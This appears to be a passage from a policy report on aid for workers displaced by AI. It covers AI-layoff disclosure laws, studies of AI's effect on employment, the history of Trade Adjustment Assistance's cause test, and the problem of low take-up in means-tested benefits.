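California's law has the fullest definition. Establishments there with 75 or more employees must already give notice before laying off at least 50 people within 30 days, closing, or moving 100 miles or more. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) adds to these notices. If AI or other automated technology "replacing or automating employment positions" caused the cuts in whole or in substantial part, the employer must also list the occupations and number of jobs affected, the functions it will automate, and the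 type of technology. The state will publish summaries every quarter.

The reference to replacing or automating positions fits a chatbot that takes over calls. It might also cover cuts that managers make because they expect a chatbot to take over, but it fits badly if a rival's AI won the customers or if the insurer cut clerks to pay for software elsewhere. The law does not define "substantial part", so each employer first judges for itself whether its cuts qualify. Maria's insurer would not have to make that judgement, because it cut 25 people and the threshold is 50.

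Legislators rewrote the causal test repeatedly. An earlier draft covered positions eliminated "in whole or primarily" because of AI and applied to cuts of 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was less, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. The June 2026 version covered only layoffs of 50 or more workers caused "in whole" by AI or other automation (Thomson Reuters, 2026). Almost any employer could have avoided coverage by citing one other reason for the layoffs. Later amendments widened the test to its final wording, as the digests of successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) show.

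The drafts that CalMatters summarises let displaced workers bid first for other jobs at larger employers, and required companies to tell the state when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI. The final law drops both requirements and only asks the state to study such hiring stops and report by January 2028. Without the bidding right, employers have less reason to hide that AI caused a layoff, but workers also get less help. It is unclear when the law takes effect. Giella gives July 2027, but the text sets no date, and most California laws take effect on 1 January of the following year.

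Connecticut's law, signed in June, requires employers to disclose in WARN notices whether workforce reductions are connected to AI or another technological change. "Connected" is so broad that a company that moved its records to new software in the same month as a layoff could reasonably be unsure whether it had to disclose the move.

The federal bill would cover more than mass layoffs. Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced it in 2025, and a House version followed in June 2026. Companies and federal agencies would report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, which would publish the results. Sara Jacobs, a House sponsor, says the data would also cover hiring and retraining. New York's legislature passed a similar measure, the AI Labor Information Act, which was awaiting the governor's signature in late August. The New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call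 for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) lists what employers would report each year, including staff displaced, hours cut, jobs created and posts not refilled because of AI.

Annual reports could capture job losses that layoff notices miss, but employers would still have to judge the cause. In its economic policy framework, Anthropic (2026) recommends focusing on what officials can observe directly, such as how much a company uses AI and how productive its workers are. Employers would find these measures harder to misreport, and researchers could compare them with later job losses.

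### What the statistics can show

Researchers can compare groups of workers who differ in AI exposure, which avoids having to ask anyone about motives. The best-known American study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), which used monthly records for millions of workers from the payroll company ADP. It sorted occupations by AI exposure and compared age groups, allowing for changes that affected a whole firm. The 16% relative decline for young workers that Sperling cites comes from the November 2025 update; the first version put it at 13%. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

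Comparing workers within the same firm helps rule out general business trouble as the cause of job losses, because a struggling company should cut jobs exposed to AI and unexposed jobs alike. It doesn't rule out other causes specific to the exposed occupations. Technology companies, for example, hired many young programmers in 2021 and might have hired fewer afterwards even without AI.

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), two economists at Anthropic, built a measure of exposure that combines what language models could do with what people use Anthropic's model Claude for at work. Their *Labor market impacts of AI* found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022. It also found that young people had become about 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation, though this result barely reached statistical significance. Claude's users may not be typical,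 and Anthropic warns that one company's data gives only a partial picture.

Other studies found smaller effects. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Budget Lab at Yale, 2025) compared how quickly the mix of American occupations had changed since the release of ChatGPT with how quickly it changed in the early years of office computers and the internet. The mix was changing slightly faster than in those periods, but the shift had begun before ChatGPT came out. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours, and compared people and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with those that had not. Users saved about 3% of their working time, and the study could rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 1%.

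These results are less contradictory than they seem. Both an economy-wide measure and an average across Danish workers can miss a problem confined to people in their early twenties. The Danish comparison would also miss any harm that fell equally on users and non-users, such as fewer vacancies across a whole occupation. Its data stop in 2024, and both AI and its use at work have advanced a great deal since. National figures still show no broad collapse. US unemployment was 4.1% in October 2026, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

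Slower hiring of young people is the clearest warning sign of displacement by AI, but a test of whether AI caused a job loss is hard to apply to it. Suppose that without AI, firms would have employed 100 young people in an occupation, and they employ 84. Nobody can identify the 16 people who would have had the missing jobs, and most of them were never laid off.

### From a group to a person

The difficulty remains even when a study shows that AI caused layoffs. Suppose an occupation has 1,300 layoffs in a year and would have had 1,000 without AI. Assume for now that AI saved no jobs there. AI then caused the extra 300 layoffs, or 23% of the total. An official who knows only a claimant's occupation should put the chance that AI caused the layoff at 23%.

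Many legal tests require a claimant to show that something is more likely than not, meaning a chance above 50%. Based on these statistics, all 1,300 workers would fail this test, including the 300 who did lose their jobs to AI. If *E* is the number of layoffs expected without AI and *O* is the number observed, AI's share is (*O* − *E*)/*O*. This share exceeds half only if *O* is more than twice *E*. With 1,000 layoffs expected in the occupation, no one would qualify until layoffs passed 2,000, and then every laid-off worker would.

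The opposite approach, presumptive eligibility, treats everyone in a listed occupation, industry or layoff as qualified without individual proof. It admits all 1,300 workers, including the 1,000 who lost their jobs for reasons other than AI.

Evidence about each employer can help. Suppose 240 of the 300 workers displaced by AI and 200 of the other 1,000 came from firms that had automated similar tasks in the past year. AI displaced 240 of these 440 workers, or 55%, so all 440 pass the test.

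| Rule | Paid, AI caused the loss (of 300) | Paid, something else did (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| More likely than not, from occupation alone | 0 | 0 |
| More likely than not, with evidence of automation at the firm | 240 | 200 |
| Presumptive eligibility for the occupation | 300 | 1,000 |

The middle row looks like a reasonable compromise only because relatively few of the other 1,000 workers came from firms that automated. If 300 of them had, AI's share among workers with this evidence would be 240 out of 540, or 44%, and everyone would fail again. As AI spreads, more workers who lose their jobs for unrelated reasons will come from firms that use it, so this kind of evidence will become less useful.

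A government could also pay all 1,300 workers 23% of the benefit. This would cost the same as paying 300 of them in full, but each worker displaced by AI would get less than a quarter of what the legislature intended.

All of these calculations depend on the figure of 1,000, which nobody can observe. If there would have been between 900 and 1,100 layoffs without AI, AI's share is between 15% and 31%. AI may also save some jobs, for instance by helping a struggling firm stay in business. If it prevented 200 of the 1,000 expected layoffs, it caused 500 of the 1,300 that happened, or 38%. The extra layoffs are therefore a minimum estimate of how many people AI displaced.

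### What workers believe

A claims process also relies on workers to suspect that AI caused their job loss. *Misattributed blame?* (Wu, 2022) gives some reason to doubt that they will. Wu used the 2016 American National Election Studies, a nationally representative survey, to compare people's attitudes with their jobs' risk of automation. Workers at higher risk were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and to favour limits on immigration, even after she allowed for the usual explanations of those views. Wu argues that people tend to blame foreign workers and immigrants for economic harm and to discount technology's role.

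The survey is only indirect evidence because it measured political attitudes, and many respondents had not lost a job. People in jobs at risk of automation can also have good reasons to oppose a trade deal. But the finding suggests that some workers displaced by technology would never think of filing a claim.

Workers in 2026 could make the opposite mistake and blame AI too often, because they hear a great deal about it, as workers in 2016 did about trade and immigration. Maria saw the chatbot arrive but was never told about the lost client, so she may blame the chatbot for everything. But a colleague whose calls went to the contractor abroad may not know that the contractor answers most of them with AI.

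## Running a programme that tests the cause

For sixty years, the United States tested whether trade had caused workers' job losses under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). Its officials had an easier task than those of an AI programme would, because imports leave customs records, whereas a company can start using AI without telling anyone. Even so, the officials often disagreed about similar cases, and the programme missed most of the people Congress had meant to help.

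### How a TAA claim worked

To claim Trade Adjustment Assistance, a group of workers first had to convince the Department of Labor that they had lost their jobs because of trade, and then each worker applied to a state office for benefits. The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers and the TAA Reauthorization Act of 2015* (2021) describes the rules in force from 2015 to mid-2021.

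Under those rules Maria would have had a fairly good claim, thanks to the contractor abroad rather than the chatbot. She and two colleagues could have filled in a two-page petition, or her employer, a union or a state agency could have filed one for them. Between 1974 and 2016, groups of workers filed 38% of petitions, companies 36%, and unions and state career centres 13% each, according to Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*

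An investigator in Washington would then have asked the insurer for confidential business data, with a subpoena if necessary. The legal question was whether foreign trade "contributed importantly" to the layoffs. This meant that trade had to be an important cause, but it could be less important than some other cause. A group could pass in several ways:

- The firm's sales or output had fallen while competing imports had risen.
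- The firm had moved the work abroad, or had started buying the same goods or services from a foreign supplier.
- The firm supplied a certified firm or finished its products, and either did at least 20% of its business with that firm or cut jobs largely because it lost that business.

The contractor took over the work of ten of the 25 clerks the insurer laid off, so Maria's group would probably have passed the test on the second ground.

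From 2002 the department had to decide within 40 days of receiving a complete petition. If it refused, the group had 30 days to ask for reconsideration and 60 days to appeal to the U.S. Court of International Trade. Some appeals succeeded. In a case about oil and gas workers, the court sent a refusal back partly because the department had not explained why its way of comparing the firm's sales figures was reasonable.

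Certification covered everyone the insurer laid off from Maria's division, from up to a year before the petition until two years after the decision, so nobody had to work out which ten clerks had lost their jobs to the contractor. This also saved a lot of work, because each investigation covered roughly a hundred people on average. By Hyman's figures, about 84,000 petitions covered an estimated 8.2 million workers.

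Maria would then have applied for her own benefits. She needed to have worked for the insurer in at least 26 of the previous 52 weeks and to qualify for unemployment insurance. Unless she obtained a waiver, she also had to start an approved course within 26 weeks of the layoff or the certification, whichever came later. The programme paid for the course. Once her unemployment insurance ran out, it also paid her the same weekly amount for as long as she stayed in training, up to 130 weeks in total. At $440 a week, 130 weeks of benefits come to $57,200, five times what 26 weeks of unemployment insurance alone would pay. Workers aged 50 or over could choose wage insurance instead.

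This was generous by American standards, but it was slow. After a certification, the state had to get the workers' names from the employer, write to them and bring them in for an appointment. *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (D'Amico and Schochet, 2012), which summarises the official evaluation, reports that participation did not peak until the third quarter after workers claimed unemployment insurance. Leibenluft reports that even successful applicants often waited months or years between losing their jobs and getting any help.

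### How the standard governed reach

The original test, from 1962, was much harder to pass. Workers had to show that imports were the major cause of their job loss and that a trade agreement had caused the rise in imports. In more than six years, groups filed only 26 petitions and officials approved none. Leibenluft blames the wording of the law, an even stricter reading of it by the tariff commission that decided the cases, and neglect by the White House. The first approvals came in November 1969, after the commission began to read the law more liberally.

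Congress loosened the test in 1974 and gave officials 60 days to decide. They certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981. The approval rate was 65% in the late 1970s and reached 81% in 1980, when nearly 700,000 workers qualified.

A high approval rate does not mean the money went to the people who needed it most. Studies from the time found that certified workers were not out of work for longer than other displaced workers and were more likely to get their old jobs back. Some had probably lost a few months' pay in a downturn but not their careers.

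In 1981 Congress cut the weekly payment to the level of unemployment insurance, and the Reagan administration took a harder line on claims. Officials approved fewer than 15% of petitions in 1981 and 1982, down from 81%. The mix of petitions may also have changed, but the effect of imports on American factories can't have changed enough in a year to explain the fall. Far fewer workers applied, and one expert thought many workers believed the government had abolished the programme. By 1982 only about 30,000 people were receiving its cash benefits.

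The programme did not keep pace with the next big wave of job losses. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson estimate that competition from Chinese imports cost the United States as many as 2 million jobs in the early to mid-2000s. Leibenluft compares this with the number of workers TAA covered between 2004 and 2006, which averaged about 130,000 a year. Fewer than 50,000 a year started training. The comparison is imperfect because the job losses built up over a longer period, but it probably overstates the programme's reach, because TAA also covered people who lost jobs to imports from other countries.

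Some of those missing workers got help from other programmes. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), Autor, Dorn and Hanson compared local areas that faced different amounts of Chinese competition. For every extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker, government payments to individuals rose by about $58 per person. Only about 23 cents of this came from TAA, the programme Congress had designed for trade losses, while more than $8 came from disability insurance and about $18 from medical benefits. Disability insurance is a poor substitute because it goes to people who can no longer work, and few of them ever return to a job.

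Besides the groups that were refused, many never filed a petition. Service workers could not qualify until 2009. After a group was certified, states wrote to every worker on the employer's list, but D'Amico and Schochet found that only about half of eligible workers received a significant benefit or service. Some states did more, such as paying former colleagues to contact people who had not responded.

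Congress also kept changing the rules. Service workers lost eligibility in 2014, regained it in 2015 and lost it again in July 2021, so the strength of Maria's claim would have depended on the year. The 2021 change also excluded most workers whose employers had moved production to countries without an American trade agreement, including China. A year later the programme stopped accepting new groups, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2022) explains.

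People kept applying for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) after it was terminated. By March 2025 the U.S. Department of Labor held 1,147 petitions covering 192,296 workers, none of which it was allowed to investigate, according to its *TAA Termination Impacts* (2025). It also had to turn away workers it had already certified if their employers had not let them go by the end of June 2022, including about 1,900 at an Electrolux factory in Tennessee. A House bill introduced in March 2026, the *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act*, shares its name with an unsuccessful 2021 bill that would have extended the programme to 2028.

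### The same case before two investigators

Hyman found that a petition's result depended partly on who handled it. The department assigned petitions mainly by investigators' workloads, and some investigators approved far more than others. For each petition, he calculated the share of all other petitions that the same investigator had approved. He then compared workers from the same industry, adjusting for the investigator's experience in that industry.

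Workers were about six percentage points more likely to win certification when their investigator's approval rate was ten points higher. Moving Maria's petition from an investigator who approved 40% of cases to one who approved 80% would therefore have raised her chance of success by about 24 points, without any change in the facts of her case.

This does not show which investigators were right. Strict investigators may have refused workers whom imports had hurt, and lenient ones may have approved workers whose employer was failing anyway. A government that adopts a cause test should expect both kinds of mistake, and workers cannot choose their investigator. About 80% of the workers in Hyman's data had investigators who approved between 20% and 80% of cases. He takes this as a sign that the effect of trade was hard to judge in most applicants' industries.

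The approval rate was also 22 percentage points higher for petitions from companies than for those from state career centres. Companies may have filed only when they had a strong case, but they held the evidence too and could produce it more easily.

I expect investigators would disagree more about AI than about imports. A TAA investigator could check whether imports of a product had risen. No official statistics track how many billing questions chatbots answer, so an AI investigator would rely much more on the employer's account, and the disclosure laws have shown the problems with that.

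### Whether certification helped

Because some investigators were more lenient than others, Hyman could also measure how certification affected earnings. Workers assigned to lenient investigators were otherwise much like those assigned to strict ones, so any later gap in their earnings probably came from the programme. He followed about 300,000 displaced workers through employers' payroll filings in 24 states and Washington, DC.

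Certified workers gave up about $10,000 of income while they trained. Ten years later, they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers without certification. Roughly two-thirds of this came from more time in work and one-third from higher pay. In areas with high unemployment, certified workers were 20 percentage points more likely to move to a different local labour market and 28 points more likely to change industry.

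The official evaluation, by Mathematica and Social Policy Research Associates, was more negative. D'Amico and Schochet report a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant, split about equally between participants and everyone else. The two headline numbers are similar in size and opposite in sign, but they measure different things.

| | Hyman | D'Amico and Schochet |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Workers with lenient and strict investigators | Participants and similar people on unemployment insurance |
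| Period | Earnings records from 1990 to 2011 | Mostly people who lost their jobs in 2005 or 2006 |
| Follow-up | Ten years | Four years |
| What the figure counts | Workers' earnings | All benefits minus all costs |
| Result | $50,000 gain | $53,802 loss |

Hyman's $50,000 figure leaves out what the programme cost taxpayers. When he includes it, the result depends on how much the taxes that fund the programme harm the economy. If each dollar of tax costs the economy an extra 25 cents, the programme earns a return of 9.1% a year. At 50 cents the return is 4%, and at 75 cents it is zero. D'Amico and Schochet discounted future benefits by 4% a year, so by that standard, on Hyman's estimates, the programme would roughly break even at 50 cents, which is much better than a loss of $53,802.

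Timing explains some of the remaining difference. Participants in the official evaluation spent an average of 80 weeks in the programme, and about half of the trainees finished after the Great Recession had begun. Many people in the comparison group had gone back to work before the recession. When the evaluation ended after four years, participants had nearly caught up with the comparison group in employment and were earning between the same amount and $3,300 a year less. A longer follow-up might have found gains, but for the programme to pay off for participants, they would have had to earn at least $757 a year more than the comparison group until retirement, or $2,124 more using the broader of the two comparison groups.

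The comparison groups differed too. D'Amico and Schochet matched participants with other claimants on age, education, past earnings and many other characteristics, but could not match them on everything. A factory worker whose whole industry is moving abroad may have worse prospects than an otherwise similar worker from a healthy industry, and some of that disadvantage would then have been counted as an effect of the programme. Hyman's method largely avoids this problem, so I find his estimate of the effect on earnings more convincing.

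His estimate may still be too high. He averages the gain over all certified workers, whether or not they used the programme. If only half of them did, as in the official evaluation, each user would have gained about $100,000, or nearly four years of their old pay, which seems like a lot for a vocational course. The estimate also best describes borderline petitions, because the choice of investigator made no difference to the obvious ones. His data mainly cover stand-alone factories.

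Both studies suggest that training mattered more than the weekly payments. About half of the participants in the official evaluation took the payments without TAA-funded training, and they did worse than the comparison group throughout. The findings differ on whether longer training helps more. In Hyman's data, the annual gain disappeared within ten years overall but lasted in states with longer courses. D'Amico and Schochet found no clear link between the length of training and later success. Neither study randomly assigned people to long or short courses.

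We can't learn much from this about which courses would help people whose work AI can do. Office clerk was among the most common jobs that TAA trainees prepared for between 2001 and 2007, and it is now one of the more exposed to AI.

### The EU's adjustment fund

The European Union also started with a trade test, but dropped it in stages. The European Globalisation Adjustment Fund, created in 2007, at first helped only workers who had lost their jobs because of changes in world trade. The EU added the financial crisis as a qualifying cause in 2009. The fund's 2021 rules cover any major restructuring, whether caused by trade, a recession, the move away from fossil fuels or automation.

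Under these rules, officials mainly check how large the layoff is. The minimum is normally 200 job losses within a few months, down from 1,000 when the fund began. The national government has to apply and pay part of the cost. The fund pays for retraining, job-search help and similar services, which workers get in addition to ordinary unemployment benefits. If Maria worked in Europe, she would not have to show what the chatbot did, but her layoff of 25 people would be far too small to qualify.

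The fund has also remained small. It offered help to roughly 170,000 people in its first 15 years, whereas TAA certified more than 100,000 workers in a typical year. The European Court of Auditors found in 2013 that applications took an average of about 41 weeks to approve, and that a third of the money went on income support that national governments would have paid anyway. Widening the list of causes did not address either problem, because both came from how the EU and national governments shared the work and the costs.

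A later evaluation for the European Commission found that about 60% of the people who received help between 2014 and 2020 later found work. It is hard to tell how much the fund contributed to this, because 66% of long-tenured displaced workers in the January 2026 American survey had also found work again, mostly without any special programme.

### The AI Dividend

The AI Dividend, a small American charity pilot that began in March 2026, pays $1,000 a month and judges case by case whether AI caused a job loss.

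A programme that tests whether AI caused a job loss is easier for a charity to run than for a government. A charity can choose the most persuasive applicants, stop when its money runs out and refuse people without giving them a right of appeal. A government that creates a legal entitlement has to judge everyone who applies and treat similar cases alike.

As a rough estimate, if each case takes ten hours and an official works 1,800 hours a year, fewer than 800 officials could review 142,000 claims in a year. That is about the number of job cuts employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026. But workers whose employers never mentioned AI could also apply. About 2.5 million Americans a year lost jobs to layoffs and closures between 2023 and 2025. If they all applied, the government would need about 13,700 officials working at the same rate, and Hyman's results suggest that those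 officials would often disagree.

Deciding the cause of a whole layoff at once, as TAA did, would reduce the number of decisions. This works less well when a company cuts one post at a time, or when a freelancer loses clients and there is no group to file a petition.

### Presumptions, lists and deadlines

Most proposals to fix these problems would reduce what officials have to prove. Leibenluft thinks TAA's designers worried too much about paying the wrong workers, and recommends presumptive eligibility for an AI programme, perhaps based on a list of high-risk occupations or industries.

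A list of eligible jobs would be quick to apply and would remove most disagreements between investigators. But the programme would also pay many people whose job losses had nothing to do with AI, and it would refuse people whose jobs narrowly missed the list, however strong their evidence, unless the government let them prove their case individually. If "customer service representative" is on the list and "office coordinator" is not, Maria's eligibility could depend on what the insurer called her job.

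The payroll filings that Hyman used, which American employers submit for unemployment insurance, recorded earnings but not occupations. Officials would have to trust the worker or the employer to give the right job title, or require employers to include it in their filings. Someone would also have to update the list of covered occupations as AI improved, while unions and trade associations lobbied for theirs to be included.

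Listing employers instead of occupations, which is roughly what TAA did, avoids the argument over job titles. But it gives a listed employer an incentive to cut more jobs. Once TAA had certified a factory, anyone it laid off over the next two years could claim, so managers could make further layoffs knowing that the government would support the workers. Hyman left these later layoffs out of his study because he worried that they would distort the results.

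Andrew Dunn, a Harvard law student, suggests that states could enrol workers automatically when their employer files a WARN notice. Nobody would have to file a petition, and help could begin before the last day of work. If a state enrolled everyone who received a notice, it would give up the cause test for large layoffs. If it enrolled only those whose notice mentioned AI, workers would depend on employers ticking a box, which none in New York had done. Either way, Maria would get nothing, because her layoff was too small to require a notice.

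Deadlines are the least controversial remedy. State officials told the evaluators that the 40-day limit had sped up decisions and got workers into services sooner. However, the 40 days began only when the department received a complete petition. If Maria's group had taken three months to learn about the programme and file, a decision on the fortieth day would still have come more than four months after the layoff. Leibenluft would set a limit that runs from the layoff, which would be hard to meet unless employers or states filed automatically.

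In 2002, Congress also set a deadline for workers, who had to start training within 8 weeks of certification or 16 weeks of losing their jobs, whichever was later, or lose their weekly payments. Some officials felt this rushed people who had just lost a career. States responded by issuing so many waivers that they largely cancelled the deadline and created a great deal of paperwork.

A deadline for officials also needs a rule for when they miss it. Suppose a department can investigate 1,000 petitions in the time allowed and 1,500 arrive. If the remaining 500 succeed automatically, the programme pays some groups that nobody has checked. If they fail automatically, workers lose benefits because the department was short of staff, and this would be most likely during a wave of layoffs.

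## Testing income and need

With a means test, officials don't have to determine why somebody lost a job. They need to know what a family earns and owns, and employers, banks and tax offices already hold most of that information. Governments also have far more experience with means tests than with cause tests. About 30% of people in the UK received some form of means-tested support in 2023, according to *Unclaimed Support* (Popova, Vella and colleagues, 2026). The most persistent problem with means tests is that many people entitled to the money never get it.

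### How many eligible people claim

Estimates of take-up for six large benefits range from about 60% to almost 90%:

- **US food assistance (SNAP):** 88% in fiscal 2022. The Department of Agriculture compares its case records with a survey-based estimate of how many people qualify.
- **US earned income tax credit**, which tops up low wages through the tax system: 78% in tax year 2022, according to the IRS's *EITC participation rates by state*. The Census Bureau uses survey answers to work out who qualifies and tax records to see who received the credit. A different survey puts the figure at 80.8%.
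- **Pension Credit**, which tops up low pensions in Britain: 62% in 2023/24, as Credit Connect's *Up to £2.5bn Pension Credit goes unclaimed by 950,000 eligible families* (2025) reports. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) links a household survey to its own benefit records.
- **Universal Credit**, the UK's main working-age benefit, together with the benefits it replaced: about 60% in 2023. This is Popova and colleagues' estimate from survey data. In DWP's *Income-related benefits* (2025), the department explained that it could not complete an official measure while claimants were still moving from the old benefits.
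- **German basic income support** for people of working age: 61% to 62% between 2018 and 2020. Wiemers (2025), in *Non-Take-Up of Unemployment Benefit II in Germany*, modelled eligibility from a survey and corrected people's answers about receipt with employment agency records.
- **France's minimum income benefit, the RSA:** 66%, from a 2022 study by the social ministry's statisticians that the Assemblée nationale cites. They matched a survey to tax and benefit records.

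All of these figures rely on an estimate of how many people are eligible, because nobody can observe that number directly. Suppose 100 households qualify for a benefit and 65 receive it. If ten of the 65 forget to mention it to a survey interviewer, measured take-up falls to 55%. If researchers also wrongly count another 20 households as eligible because the survey missed their savings, measured take-up falls to 46%.

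Both errors probably affect Pension Credit. Popova and colleagues estimate take-up at only 40% to 50% from publicly available survey data, well below the official figure, and suspect that pensioners underreport both the benefit and their savings. *Zusammenführung sozialstaatlicher Leistungen und Verbesserung finanzieller Arbeitsanreize* (Bruckmeier, 2026) lists non-take-up estimates for the German benefit ranging from 35% to 71%. The highest come from a general household survey, and the lower ones from a survey that deliberately samples benefit recipients.

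French estimates for the in-work benefit, the *prime d'activité*, have changed even more. The Sénat cites a 2017 estimate of 30% for non-take-up, while the Assemblée nationale gives 39%. Gayet (2026), in *Non-recours à la prime d'activité*, finds that half of eligible households were not claiming the benefit at the end of 2021. Some of this rise may be real, but differences in method could easily explain a gap of a few points between two countries.

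### Learning, compliance and stigma

Herd and Moynihan (2018), in *Administrative Burden*, divide the burden of claiming into learning costs, compliance costs (such as forms, interviews and repeated reports) and psychological costs (such as stigma and loss of privacy).

People can be unaware of benefits meant for them. According to Bruckmeier, 8% of German household heads on basic income support had never heard of housing benefit. Among all household heads with children, whether or not they were on basic income support, 16% did not know about the child supplement. A family on basic income support would move to these benefits if its earnings rose a little. *Wie sichtbar ist der Sozialstaat?* (2026) finds that people who might qualify for a benefit are generally more likely to know about it, so surveys of the whole population overstate the problem.

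Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-Up and Targeting*, used a randomised trial to separate the effect of learning about a benefit from the effect of getting help to apply for it. The trial covered about 30,000 Pennsylvanians aged 60 or over who were on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, but not on food assistance. Most were very likely to qualify for food assistance. Some received a letter telling them they were likely to qualify, others received the letter and an offer of help with the application, and a control group received nothing. After nine months, 6% of the control group had enrolled, compared with 11% of those who got only the letter and 18% of those offered help.

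Information raised enrollment by five percentage points, and practical help raised it by another seven. But 82% of the people offered both did not enroll. Some may have been ineligible or uninterested, and others may have faced problems that a phone call could not solve.

In *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits*, Bhargava and Manoli (2015) tried to isolate the effect of stigma. They sent different mailings to 35,050 American taxpayers who had failed to claim the earned income tax credit despite an earlier notice. A simpler form and a prominent statement of the benefit amount both increased claims, but wording meant to reduce stigma did not. This is only weak evidence that stigma is unimportant, since a sentence in a letter might do little to relieve it. In the German survey behind *To Waive Welfare Benefits*, many people in low-income households said they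 would forgo basic income support if they were entitled to it, and stigma was one of the reasons.

Reminders have also failed. *Can Nudges Increase Take-Up of the EITC?* (Linos, Prohofsky and colleagues, 2022) reports six experiments, with more than a million observations, that varied the message's wording, design, sender and delivery method. None had a detectable effect on whether people filed a tax return or claimed the credit. Reminders seem to work when the remaining task is small. Bhargava and Manoli's taxpayers had already filed and only needed to return a short form, whereas the households in Linos's experiments still had to file a tax return.

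Having to keep proving eligibility can also cause people who have already enrolled to lose benefits. In June 2018 Arkansas began to require some adults on Medicaid to do 80 hours a month of work, study or similar activities and to report them, at first only through a website. About 18,000 people lost coverage by the end of the year. Sommers, Goldman and colleagues (2019), in *Medicaid Work Requirements*, surveyed people in the affected age group and estimated that more than 95% either already met the requirement or should have been exempt. A third had heard nothing about the policy. They found no increase in employment. If displaced workers had to prove their income or job searches every month to receive relief, they would risk losing it in a similar way each time.

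### Whether burdens keep out the right people

Some economists think a little inconvenience is useful. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) argued in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* that a burden can deter people who don't badly need the money, while those who do will put up with it. The government then spends less on the better-off without having to investigate them.

The model that Wiemers uses for take-up shows what this argument requires. Let *y* be a household's income, *b* the benefit and *C* the burden of claiming it, and let *U* measure how much good a given income does. The household claims if

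*U*(*y* + *b*) − *C* > *U*(*y*).

An extra dollar usually helps a poorer person more. Suppose one person lives on $1,000 a month, another on $2,000, and both could claim $200. The payment would raise the poorer person's income by 20% and the other's by 10%. If neither would do the paperwork for a rise of less than 15%, only the poorer person would claim.

This works only if *C* is about the same for both. If illness, poor literacy or the lack of a computer means that the poorer person needs a rise of 25% to make the effort worthwhile, neither claims, and the burden saves money by excluding the person the benefit was for.

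Kleven and Kopczuk (2011), in *Transfer Program Complexity and the Take-Up of Social Benefits*, consider why governments make benefits difficult to claim. In their model, complexity is a by-product of checking eligibility. More demanding questions catch people who don't qualify, but they also discourage people who do. The best design in the model still involves a good deal of complexity, unless the programme is universal.

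Pension Credit records give some support to Nichols and Zeckhauser. According to DWP's *Analysis of households potentially eligible for Pension Credit* (2025), 30% of households entitled to less than £5 a week received the benefit, compared with 86% of those entitled to more than £150. But about a third of non-claimants were missing out on £50 or more a week, and these households accounted for 72% of the unclaimed money. They were losing about £100 a week on average. The department's records did not include savings, and some of these households probably had enough to make them ineligible.

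Take-up of Universal Credit follows a similar pattern. In 2023, about 65% of the poorest quarter of eligible people claimed it, compared with 41% of the quarter with the highest incomes. Disabled people and lone parents were also more likely to claim. Popova and colleagues interpret this as partly self-screening, which seems fair, but about a third of the poorest quarter did not claim.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on who responds to help with enrolling. In Pennsylvania, people who enrolled because of the letter or the assistance had higher incomes and were healthier than those who enrolled without it, so the existing burdens had kept out the less needy more than the most needy. However, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo also found signs that needier people made larger mistakes about whether claiming was worthwhile, so not claiming did not prove that they could do without the money.

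Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, found the opposite pattern when the Social Security Administration closed local offices that helped people apply for disability benefits. In the surrounding areas, applications fell by 10% and the number of recipients by 16%. In an area with 100 applications and 50 awards, that would mean ten fewer applications and eight fewer awards. The closures either discouraged people who would mostly have qualified or left others to submit weaker applications. The losses were largest among people with little education and moderately severe conditions.

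Administrative burdens seem to discourage people with less to gain, at least in the larger British and American programmes. But they also exclude people for being ill, badly informed or poor at paperwork. A government that wants to keep better-off people out of a benefit can set a lower income limit, which does not depend on how well people fill in forms.

### Why newly displaced workers fit badly

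A worker who has just lost a job may have almost no income and still appear well off in a means test. Last year's tax return shows a full year's pay. Savings meant to last until retirement, or severance pay meant to cover several months, can push the household over an asset limit. Universal Credit, for example, pays nothing to a household with more than £16,000 in savings.

Germany tried to soften this rule by ignoring savings of up to €40,000 for one person, plus €15,000 for each further household member, during a claimant's first year on basic income support. Bruckmeier, Sommer and colleagues, in *Bewertung und Relevanz der Karenzzeit beim Vermögen im Bürgergeld*, report that only 2% of recipients had savings in the range affected by this exemption, compared with 14% of people not receiving the benefit. The exemption therefore mattered little to existing claimants but could matter a great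 deal to employed people who later lost their jobs.

Most of the job centre staff surveyed still thought the grace period was of little use because it conflicted with their idea of need. In December 2025 the government approved a bill that would replace the benefit and change its savings rules, according to Ortmann (2025).

Means-tested programmes also tend to miss people who have never claimed before. Wiemers found that German households with a longer history of receiving basic income support were more likely to claim it when eligible, while those with higher earning potential were less likely. In Britain, DWP found that 63% of households receiving Pension Credit had claimed an out-of-work benefit in the previous 20 years, compared with 36% of households that seemed eligible but were not claiming.

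These are correlations, and people with good earnings histories may reasonably expect to need help only briefly. But they can be wrong, particularly if AI has reduced hiring across their occupation. A bookkeeper may miss several months of relief payments before she realises that she won't find work soon.

Irregular earnings also complicate income tests. Gayet found that wages varied more from month to month in French households that failed to claim the in-work benefit than in those that claimed it. A displaced worker who moves between temporary jobs might qualify in March, lose eligibility in April and qualify again in May, reporting new figures each time.

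### A laid-off clerk, month by month

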